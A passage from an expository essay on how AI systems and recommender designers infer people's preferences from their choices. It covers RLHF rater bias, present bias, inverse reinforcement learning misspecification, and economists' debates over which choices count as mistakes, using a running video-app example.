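The same weakness affects chatbots trained on ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argues that raters' state while they work can push their answers in a consistent direction on some kinds of prompt. Raters who share working conditions may lean the same way. Random errors tend to cancel as ratings accumulate, but the reward model learns a shared lean as if it were a difference in quality. In the paper's example, raters who would otherwise split evenly between two answers choose one of them 53% of the time. In the formula, that is a reward gap of ln(53/47), or about 0.12, and training the chatbot against this reward can make the lean more visible in what it writes. The paper also cites evidence from supervised learning that larger datasets do not reliably prevent such amplification.

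*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes keeping the formula but letting β vary between comparisons, according to how reliable the designer expects the rater to be. Comparisons with a low β count for less. Suppose the video platform adds four Sunday comparisons, all in favour of the shorter evening, to the 30 nightly choices and fits one reward to all 34. Of these, 24 favour continuing, so with β = 1 throughout, the fitted reward for continuing is higher by ln(24/10), or about 0.88. If the designer keeps β = 1 for Sundays but sets it below about 0.22 for the nights, the fitted reward is higher for stopping.

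This is a sensible way to use a belief that people are less reliable late at night, but the belief has to come from outside the method. Without the Sunday answers, the belief would not change the conclusion, because 24 nights out of 30 favour continuing at any β above zero. A lower β can weaken evidence but never reverse it, so the method needs other evidence that favours the right conclusion.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers to one prompt, where a and b are of one kind and c and d of another. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. By the paper's measure, raters' choices between the two kinds favour a and b, yet the best-fitting scores are higher on average for c and d. A poorly fitting model can therefore get the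 direction of a preference wrong, but the example does not show how often this happens with real raters.

People may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for people's true preferences, but allows them to answer strategically to get a better result. It assumes nothing about the structure of these false answers. It proposes payments designed to make honesty worthwhile, so the designer changes the raters' incentives instead of modelling their dishonesty.

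### Present bias

A designer who believes that errors lean one way can write the lean into the planner. For the video user, present bias is an obvious candidate. Suppose continuing gives her immediate enjoyment worth 3 and costs her c tomorrow in tiredness, but at minute thirty she counts tomorrow's cost at only a fraction k of its size. Stopping is worth 0. If she is otherwise noisily rational with β = 1, her continuing on 80% of nights implies

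3 − kc = 1.39

so kc is about 1.61. When tomorrow counts in full, continuing is worth 3 − c. The table works this out for several values of k.

| Fraction k | Tomorrow's cost c | Value of continuing, 3 − c | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.38 | −2.38 | Stopping |
| 0.5 | 3.23 | −0.23 | Stopping |
| 0.7 | 2.31 | 0.69 | Continuing |
| 1 (no present bias) | 1.61 | 1.39 | Continuing |

The conclusion reverses near k = 0.54, where c equals 3. The log gives only one equation for two unknowns, k and c. Every row gives the same 80% chance of continuing, so a longer log of the same kind cannot help us choose between them.

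The enjoyment figure is also unknown. If it is 2 instead of 3, then at k = 0.5 the cost is 1.23 and continuing is better, whereas stopping is better at the same k in the table. In general, continuing is better when k exceeds 1 − 1.39/e, where e is the enjoyment. This threshold is 0.31 for e = 2 and 0.77 for e = 6. β now matters too, because doubling it changes the threshold as much as doubling e does. A mistake about β that was harmless under plain noisy rationality can therefore reverse the conclusion once the model includes present bias.

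Choices made in advance would help. Suppose the app lets her lock it at noon for the coming evening. She does so on 60% of days, and on unlocked evenings she continues four times in five. At noon both the enjoyment and the cost lie ahead, so the designer can apply k to both, and the locks imply that k(c − 3) = ln(60/40), about 0.41. The two equations together give k = 0.40 and c = 4.0, which makes stopping better.

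But this assumes that at noon she correctly predicts how much she will enjoy the evening. She may instead have no present bias and expect 1.21 of enjoyment from an evening that will give her 3. Her choices at noon and at night would be the same, and continuing would be better by 1.39. To rule this out, the designer needs an assumption about how well people predict their own enjoyment.

Psychologists and economists often model present bias as *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. From home, the whole plan is worth −1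 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Only exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, never produces such reversals.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any other kind of discounting, behaviour generally cannot reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. They also point out that "best" becomes ambiguous. Someone standing in the gym might do better to exercise, as she planned, or to go home, as she now prefers, and the discount function alone does not determine which is better.

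### False beliefs and temptation

People also act on false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew it was closed will infer another motive, such as a liking for walks. In the video case, a false belief can produce the same numbers as present bias. In the row with k = 0.5, the true cost is 3.23 and the user counts half of it. She might instead count tomorrow in full but believe that the cost of the late night will be only 1.61. Telling her how tired she gets could correct the false belief but probably wouldn't correct present bias.

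Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a family of planners that allows for random error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The discounters are either *naive*, expecting their future selves to keep to the plan, or *sophisticated*, foreseeing that they will change their minds. The algorithm starts with a probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes choices.

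Each walker chooses where to eat on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. One walker takes the shortest path towards the café, passes a doughnut store near the end and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. The algorithm infers that she either acts very randomly or is a naive discounter who values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut at close range. A second walker takes a long way round to the café, as a sophisticated discounter would to avoid temptation.

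Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café best, and learned that she knew the area. Each person then rated explanations of one of the two walks on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second.

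The second experiment left out the background, and 71 people wrote their own explanations of slightly altered versions of the walks. False beliefs (for example, the walker did not know about the closer doughnut store) and simple preferences (the walker liked the further one better) were now more common explanations than temptation. The algorithm ranked the same three explanations highest for each walk. The two experiments collected answers in different ways, but the contrast suggests that people diagnosed temptation largely because of what they already knew about the walker. A video platform that has only the log is closer to the second group's position.

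In the third experiment, 50 people saw three trips, on two of which the walker ended up at a doughnut store. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gave a probability of 59% that she prefers the café, and 54% of the human judges agreed. The 95% interval for the human figure extends 7 points either way and so includes an even split, which weakens the evidence of agreement. The 59% also depends on the starting probabilities, and rises if the designer gives highly random behaviour a lower one. The experiment is good evidence that people don't just count choices when they infer what someone wants, but it can't establish that they infer correctly, since the walker is fictional and has no preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list a standard other than human judgement as one of their priorities for further work.

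An error can even make someone easier to understand, if the observer models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a hole moves away from it whatever the rewards around her are worth, so an observer learns nothing about them from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger. But an observer who assumed the optimist was rational might conclude that she doesn't mind falling in.

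### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so a designer might hope to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

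They trained a neural network as the planner. The network took a description of the environment and a reward function and produced behaviour. Because of the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions. They always assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. In practice, as Shah explained to Filan, this meant using a single network for all the environments and relying on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. They also assumed either that the designer knows the reward on some tasks, so that the network can learn the person's biases from those tasks and apply them to others, or that the person is close to rational. In the near-rational version, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour.

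Shah and colleagues tested each method on twelve simulated demonstrators that moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The demonstrators included naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted planner and planners with too much or too little confidence, each with and without random error. A method's score was the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function. A network trained to assume perfect rationality averaged 67% across the twelve demonstrators, and one trained to assume noisy rationality averaged 80%. Learning the planner from known rewards averaged 90%, and learning it from a near-rational start averaged 85% or 86%, depending on the training procedure.

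So learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was also an inaccurate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm and tested it on the perfectly rational demonstrator, the score rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. Their full results support a weaker conclusion, that exact planning worked well when the assumed model of error was roughly right but could fail badly when it was not. The exact planner averaged only 72% over the twelve demonstrators, less than either way of learning the planner, because it scored about 9% on two of those that made random errors.

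The most useful result for a designer concerns prediction. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. These are the figures for the perfectly rational demonstrator:

| Method | Share of available reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, near-rational start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
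| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network without a near-rational start predicted best but was almost useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted, so a team that chose among the three models by predictive accuracy would have chosen the worst one for inferring preferences. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores but doesn't explain why the ranking is reversed.

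These assumptions fit the video user badly. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so the way she plans a journey may not reveal how she behaves with her phone in bed. Filan mentions a technique from economics that creates tasks with known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. For someone who cares only about her chance of winning, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one. An experimenter could learn a lot this way about how people plan to win tickets, but would still have to assume that they plan their evenings with the same biases. The assumption that the video user is close to rational favours the reading on which she wants to continue.

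### When the model is wrong

Any model simple enough to use will be wrong about people in some respect, and a small *misspecification* can badly distort the preferences an algorithm infers. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone with nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R, which falls slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but this person waits until the last day.

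They ran two algorithms on her behaviour. The first allowed only for random error, and after six days of waiting it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that she hardly cared about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate of R jumped back to about where it had started, because only extreme randomness could explain the whole sequence under that model. The second algorithm also allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring. If a system had been helping her on day six, the first algorithm might have led it to take the task off her list.

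Long-term plans make the problem worse. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model on which she likes boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong model would then predict her behaviour better. The wrong model would fail only when something changed. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appeared, it would predict that she'd ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and giving them priority, but a designer still needs some idea of the person's goals to know which predictions those are.

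Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much error a slightly wrong model can cause. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two rank all policies alike and 0.5 means they are almost unrelated. They prove that the inferred reward can be 0.5 or more away from the true reward however close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, although in their earlier paper they had expected a nearly correct rate to give nearly correct results. Small mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes can cause equally large errors.

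The reason is shaping, the ambiguity that remains even when the planner is known. Shaping adds the terms γV(next situation) − V(s), which cancel only if γ is the person's own discount factor. If the designer uses 0.99 and the person uses 0.98, a hundredth of V is left over at every step. V can be any size, and if it is around 1,000, the leftover is about 10 per step, enough to outweigh rewards of 1 or 2. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary considerably, so no designer can expect to know the exact figure.

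Small changes in behaviour can also greatly change the inferred preferences. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality would rank continuing first if the video user continued on 16 nights out of 30, but stopping first if she continued on 14. Skalse and Abate prove that in every model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including noisy rationality, some pairs of very different reward functions lead to almost the same behaviour. But their measure of difference ignores the size of a reward, so it counts a reversal between two nearly equal options as a large error, even though it does little harm to someone who is nearly indifferent.

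All these results describe worst cases. A V of 1,000 that corresponds to nothing in the user's life is an implausible hypothesis about her, and Skalse and Abate say that excluding such reward functions might restore some of the guarantees, as long as the true one is not excluded too. A designer who does this compensates for not knowing how people err by assuming something about what they want. That is probably reasonable in the case of V, but it is harder to justify excluding the hypothesis that somebody really does prefer videos to sleep.

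### Why better prediction does not help

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano argues that misspecification will persist even with more data and better models. He imagines a designer who has unlimited computing power and, like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, knows a person's whole policy. The designer only has to find a reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open, and that researchers had made very little progress on the general case.

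Christiano argues that if a system only has to do as well as a person, it can copy her, and a more accurate model of her behaviour is always better. A perfect copy of the video user would continue on 24 nights and stop on six. To do better than she does, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and it gets that information entirely from the model of her mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", and it cannot be judged by how accurately it predicts her behaviour.

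Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point with Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfect cure for addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across a huge range of imagined situations. But most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments, and would judge from their experience of addiction that he may not value smoking at all. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that such insights are easy to turn into formal assumptions, and conclude that standard methods would not find his true values even with unlimited data about what he would do.

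Christiano also doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He may be too pessimistic about particular cases. The designer of a medication reminder can assume that people forget their pills without explaining everything else they do, and Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another. The decision whether to play another clip is less narrow than it looks, because the right answer depends on how the user feels the next morning and how much that matters to her, and the app's log ends when she puts down her phone.

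## Deciding which choices count as mistakes

To model human error, a designer has to decide which of a person's choices are errors. This is awkward for economists who rely on revealed preferences. The economist Kirby Nielsen told Caltech that it "sounds crazy" to watch someone pick apples and then tell her that she likes oranges more. But people often say such things about themselves and each other, usually because the person contradicted herself, was swayed by something irrelevant, missed something important, or took the choice back once she saw what she had done. A designer can turn each of these reasons into a test, but each test requires some judgement about what matters to the person.

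### Choices that contradict each other

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences. The usual argument that this is irrational is the *money pump*. Suppose she owns A and will pay a penny for any swap that gives her something she prefers. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. She accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, three pence poorer. The trader can repeat this until her money runs out. Nobody wants to lose all their money for nothing, so at least one of her preferences must be a mistake.

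A reader commenting under Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* replies that the trader's victim might enjoy the swaps, in which case her three pence bought some entertainment. The reader adds that an observer who didn't know that someone enjoyed a product might think the shop was pumping money out of her each time she bought it again. Someone who goes to a funfair every week also comes home with less money and no goods. We accept enjoyment as the explanation for her spending but reject it for the victim's, because we know that people like funfair rides and few of us have met anyone who likes trading in circles. That knowledge comes from psychology and isn't in the record of swaps.

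If we know that the victim wants money and gets no pleasure from trading, the money pump shows that her preferences conflict with something she wants. But we still don't know which preference to correct. Reversing any one of the three makes her ranking consistent, and each reversal puts a different option at the top.

Real experiments also leave open which choice is the mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses one in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason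 to value it more than twice as highly. But the results don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and a system that trades on someone's behalf would need to know.

Whether two choices contradict each other also depends on how the designer describes them. Armstrong prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks he is irrational, because we treat breakfast and lunch as different situations. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if we described options by every feature of the situation, each option would be available only once. No two choices could then conflict, and we could learn very little from them about what to do next. So the designer has to decide which differences between situations to ignore. Armstrong concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter, or about what shouldn't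 matter".

### Features that should not matter

A number people have just heard can affect how much they offer for a product. This effect, called anchoring, looks like a clear case of responding to something that doesn't matter. Armstrong has never heard anybody argue that people really value goods at prices close to random numbers they recently heard.

In Armstrong's second version of the experiment, the seller either compliments or insults the buyer, and Armstrong expects buyers to offer more after a compliment. In the third, the experimenter also tells buyers that he will broadcast the whole exchange, including what they decide to pay. If offers moved by the same amount in all three versions, Armstrong would call the response to the random number in the first version a bias and the response to the broadcast perfectly rational. He would place the response to a private insult somewhere in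 between.

The second and third versions are thought experiments, but the argument depends on our reactions to identical behaviour, not on how the experiments would turn out. Armstrong explains these reactions by the stories people tell about themselves, in which a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, account for most of what they do. If a small preference isn't connected to any of these emotions, people tend to dismiss it as a quirk or a compulsion that they could lose without becoming someone else. In a typical anchoring experiment, the room is calm and nobody's pride is at stake, so we find no motive for the higher bid in these stories and call it a bias. We find one immediately when there is an insult and an audience.

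Armstrong concedes that these stories are vague and inconsistent, and that other people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. Someone who refuses a good price because the seller was rude may be wasting money or keeping his self-respect, depending on how much we think an insult should matter.

Bernheim and Rangel offer a more precise test, which is whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice for the person. A car's colour is the same whoever picks it, so a planner who has to give her a car can sensibly ask which colour she would pick. Such features belong in the description of the option. Other features concern the act of choosing, such as when she chooses or what number she has just heard. They call these *ancillary conditions*, and the planner ignores them when he evaluates the result.

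The test gives a sensible result for the random number. But applied strictly, it also classifies the broadcast as an ancillary condition, because the audience no longer sees the buyer decide if somebody else decides for her. Armstrong put those two features at opposite ends of his scale. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts may classify conditions differently, and claim only that their method works with any such classification.

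The designer of a video app would soon have to decide which choices count as mistakes. Suppose a user watches documentaries when her friends can see her viewing history and prank videos when they can't. Her friends' attention may be distorting her choices, or she may care about being the sort of person who watches documentaries. Her choices conflict only if the designer treats being seen by her friends as irrelevant rather than as part of what she is choosing.

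Even when nearly everyone agrees that a feature is irrelevant, its influence on people's choices doesn't show which choice was right. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and the experimenters varied the delivery time separately. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon. How hungry someone feels now is a bad guide to how hungry she will be next week, but that doesn't establish whether she would be better off with an apple or a Mars bar.

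### Choices made without enough information or attention

A designer might try to exclude the choices that people made badly and trust the rest. Bernheim and Rangel give an exact account of what would follow. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d the ancillary conditions. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. The designer first decides which situations to keep. He then ranks x above y, written x P* y, if

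y is not in C(X, d) for any kept situation (X, d) in which x and y are both available.

The method ranks x above y only if she never chooses y when she could have x. If she sometimes chooses each when the other is available, the method leaves them unranked.

If the person picks an option in a situation the designer has kept, this ranking places no other option available there above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property ranks more pairs of options. They also prove that the ranking can't be circular, as long as the kept situations include a choice from every finite set of options. Suppose a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a. Each option would then have another ranked above it, so the person could not have chosen any of them when all three were available, which contradicts the assumption that the kept situations include a choice from that set.

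A person whose pairwise choices form a cycle may therefore still have a usable ranking. Suppose she picks a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a when all three are on offer. The method ranks a above b and b above c, and leaves a and c unranked. If the designer excludes the three-way choice, the method also ranks c above a, so every option ranks below another.

Which option ranks higher can also depend entirely on which situation the designer excludes. A second user of the video app might be more consistent than the first. When the app asks her at noon whether it should close after thirty minutes that evening, she always says yes. When it asks her at minute thirty instead, she always continues. X is {stop, continue} both times, and only d differs.

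| Situations the designer keeps | What she chooses in them | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Noon and minute thirty | Stopping at noon, continuing at minute thirty | None |
| Noon only | Stopping | Stopping above continuing |
| Minute thirty only | Continuing | Continuing above stopping |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a reversal of this kind and give an argument for excluding each choice. Some people would trust the earlier choice, because she makes it at a distance from whatever causes lapses of self-control, such as present bias. Others would trust the later one, because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment and are too intellectual about it beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle this dispute, and that an analyst can stay neutral by keeping both choices. An app that keeps both choices still has to decide whether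 to play the next clip.

The first user shows how strict the word "never" is. At minute thirty she sometimes continued and sometimes stopped, so the method does not rank the two options even if the designer keeps only her choices at that minute. To get a ranking, he would have to exclude either the 24 nights or the six, and deciding which to exclude is what he wanted help with.

Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state their exclusions openly and justify them by objective criteria where possible. As Infante and colleagues summarise the proposal, a choice is suspect if the conditions in which it is made impair the person's ability to attend to information, to process it, or to do what she wants to do. A designer can check some of this by, for example, asking the user at minute thirty what time it is. If her answer is wrong by an hour, she probably wasn't thinking about how much sleep she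 would lose. But excluding every choice made with less than full attention would leave almost none, so he has to decide which facts she needed, and she needed to know the time only if she cares about sleep or something else that depends on it. The criterion about doing what she wants is more obviously circular, because he cannot say that the conditions at minute thirty impair her ability to stop as she wants to unless he already knows that she wants to stop.

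The test works best when the person's aim is not in dispute. Some energy companies sell the same gas or electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues, who are sceptical of most attempts to correct people's choices, accept that it may be reasonable to call this a mistake, because people want to pay less for any given amount of energy. People have no such agreed ranking of apples and Mars bars, or of sleep and videos.

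Too much choice is a harder case. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The large display may have confused her, or it may have reminded her that she doesn't much care about jam. If the designer excludes it on the grounds that it overwhelmed her, strawberry ranks above nothing. If he keeps it, the two are unranked.

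Excluding choices is also in tension with the reason Bernheim and Rangel give for respecting them. Bernheim describes their framework as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, rather than well-being or the person's underlying objectives. On this view, a choice has authority because the person made it, whatever she was trying to achieve, which makes it hard to explain why some choices lose that authority. False information is a fairly good reason to exclude a choice, since someone who takes a box because the label says "chocolates" did not choose the nails inside it. Temptation is a much weaker reason, because the user at minute thirty may know exactly what she is choosing.

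### Choices that people take back

A designer could try to avoid these judgements by letting people decide which of their own choices were mistakes. Economists have tested this idea mostly with gambles, especially the Allais paradox. The paradox can be shown with a lottery of 100 tickets. A person chooses first between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
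|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people pick Gambles 1 and 4. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you pick, and if you cover up that column, the two pairs are identical. Under the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, an outcome you will get either way should not affect your choice, so people should pick either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. Savage broke his own principle when the economist Maurice Allais put such a problem to him. He thought it over, reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, because only Gamble 1 makes a person certain of being rich.

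In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage had. They gave 29 people a version of the problem, showed each an argument for the answer they had not given, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common response, but the sample was small and the money was imaginary. Experimenters have since repeated the test with 147 people whose pay depended on their choices. About 41% broke the principle before reading the arguments and about the same share did afterwards, although many individuals switched. Of the 60 people who had broken the principle, 32 respected it after reading the argument for Savage's position, and 31 of the 87 who had respected it switched to the pattern Allais defended after reading the argument for his.

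If changing your mind after an argument proves that your first choice was a mistake, then respecting the principle was a mistake for those 31 people and breaking it was a mistake for the other 32. Both could be true, because people may want different things from a gamble. But each person read the argument for only one side, and some might have switched back after reading the other.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed people conflicts between their own decisions instead of giving them an argument from the experimenter. They count breaking a rule as a mistake if the person would stop once she understood what the rule and her choices imply. Their main laboratory study had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first decided which of several rules they wanted used to make choices for them. Six of these were standard axioms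 of rational choice. Transitivity, for example, requires that someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. Participants saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Their decisions could affect their pay, because a rule they selected might be used to make a real choice for them. If they did not select it, they would make that choice themselves.

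To test whether participants would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A in the example above. Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from earlier experiments in which people broke the axioms. People who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, and people who had not selected it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A designer who saw only the lottery choices could not have told which participants wanted to follow the axiom.

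In the last part, participants saw each rule side by side with the choices that conflicted with it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter online study with 500 people, which focused on independence, an axiom closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which one you prefer. The table gives the main results from both studies, along with those for stochastic dominance, the rule of choosing a lottery that gives a better chance of beating any given prize. The rows do not add up to 100% because some people both changed their choices and dropped the rule, or changed their choices in a way that still broke it.

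| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Stochastic dominance, laboratory | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the six axioms, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
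| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results support Savage. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom, they usually changed their choices, but when they resolved a conflict with an opposite rule, they usually dropped the rule. This suggests they were not simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

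The online results are less favourable. Participants who had selected the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit that rule just as often as those who had selected independence changed theirs to fit independence. Those who selected the opposite rule (25%, against 75% for independence) tended to score worse on comprehension questions about the task. But people can evidently revise their choices to match a rule they don't understand, so a revised choice isn't necessarily better. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often.

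Leaving a conflict unresolved also doesn't mean that someone stands by her choice. Stochastic dominance was the most popular axiom, selected by 90% of the laboratory participants, and it is hard to see why anyone would reject it. Yet they left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Some may not have followed the explanation, and others were probably tired. In a version of the study where making your own choice instead of selecting a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

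Nielsen and Rehbeck give the revised choices more authority because people made them with strictly more information. That is reasonable when a participant had simply overlooked the conflict. But the screen also presented her choices as departures from a rule, and she might have answered differently if it had first reminded her why she had wanted each lottery. The study also did not follow up on the consequences of a revision. Someone who had selected both a rule and its opposite could resolve a conflict with one and create a conflict with the other without seeing it. Theories of ideal reflection address which second thoughts deserve more trust than the first ones.

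The video platform could still use the design. On Sunday it could show the user her wish to stop next to the 24 nights when she kept watching, and let her set a lock, withdraw the wish or do nothing. Her response would be better evidence than a remark in a pop-up window, because she would see the conflict and setting a lock would mean giving up some videos.

### Whether there is a rational agent underneath

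*Preference purification* means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues take the name from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They describe a version by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker in which a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, and his answers break the rules of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The method estimates how far he distorts probabilities and gives extra weight to losses, then calculates which treatment he would choose if he did neither.

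Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell produces the errors, while the agent has consistent preferences that do not depend on how the options are presented. Psychologists have described the shell in detail, but the economists who rely on the inner agent do not explain how it reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

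Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. Purification assumes that the position of the cake would make no difference to SuperReasoner. But he can't work out how much he fancies cake from the calorie count of every item on the counter, and the sight of the cake may affect how much he fancies it, just as it does for Joe. Infante and colleagues argue that attributing such effects to errors of reasoning is a basic misconception.

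Infante and colleagues' objection goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which leaves open whether there is a fact about what a person wants. If the objection is right, there is sometimes no such fact. Joe may have no preferences between cake and fruit other than those he forms at the counter.

Hausman understands preferences as judgements about which option is better, all things considered. People can get these judgements wrong through inattention, overconfidence or addiction, which gives economists a reason to distrust some preferences as a guide to people's welfare. Economists can distrust a preference without assuming that the person has an inner rational self with the right one. But a designer who discounts a choice for this reason still needs something to put in its place, and knowing that the choice is unreliable doesn't show what that should be.

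Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural instead of procedural rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality is usually understood as whether her attitudes fit together. A designer can notice that someone's valuations of a mug don't fit together, and ask what would make them fit, without assuming that part of her already knows the right price. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't give the designer a unique price, because any valuation from $3.12 to $7.12 would be consistent if it were the same in both situations.

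Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit a rule they had already endorsed, which is some evidence for purification. But the experiment cannot show whether they discovered a preference they had held all along or formed a new one when they saw the conflict. A system that corrects someone's choices without asking her assumes that she already holds the preference, because it acts before she has had a chance to see the conflict and form a new one.

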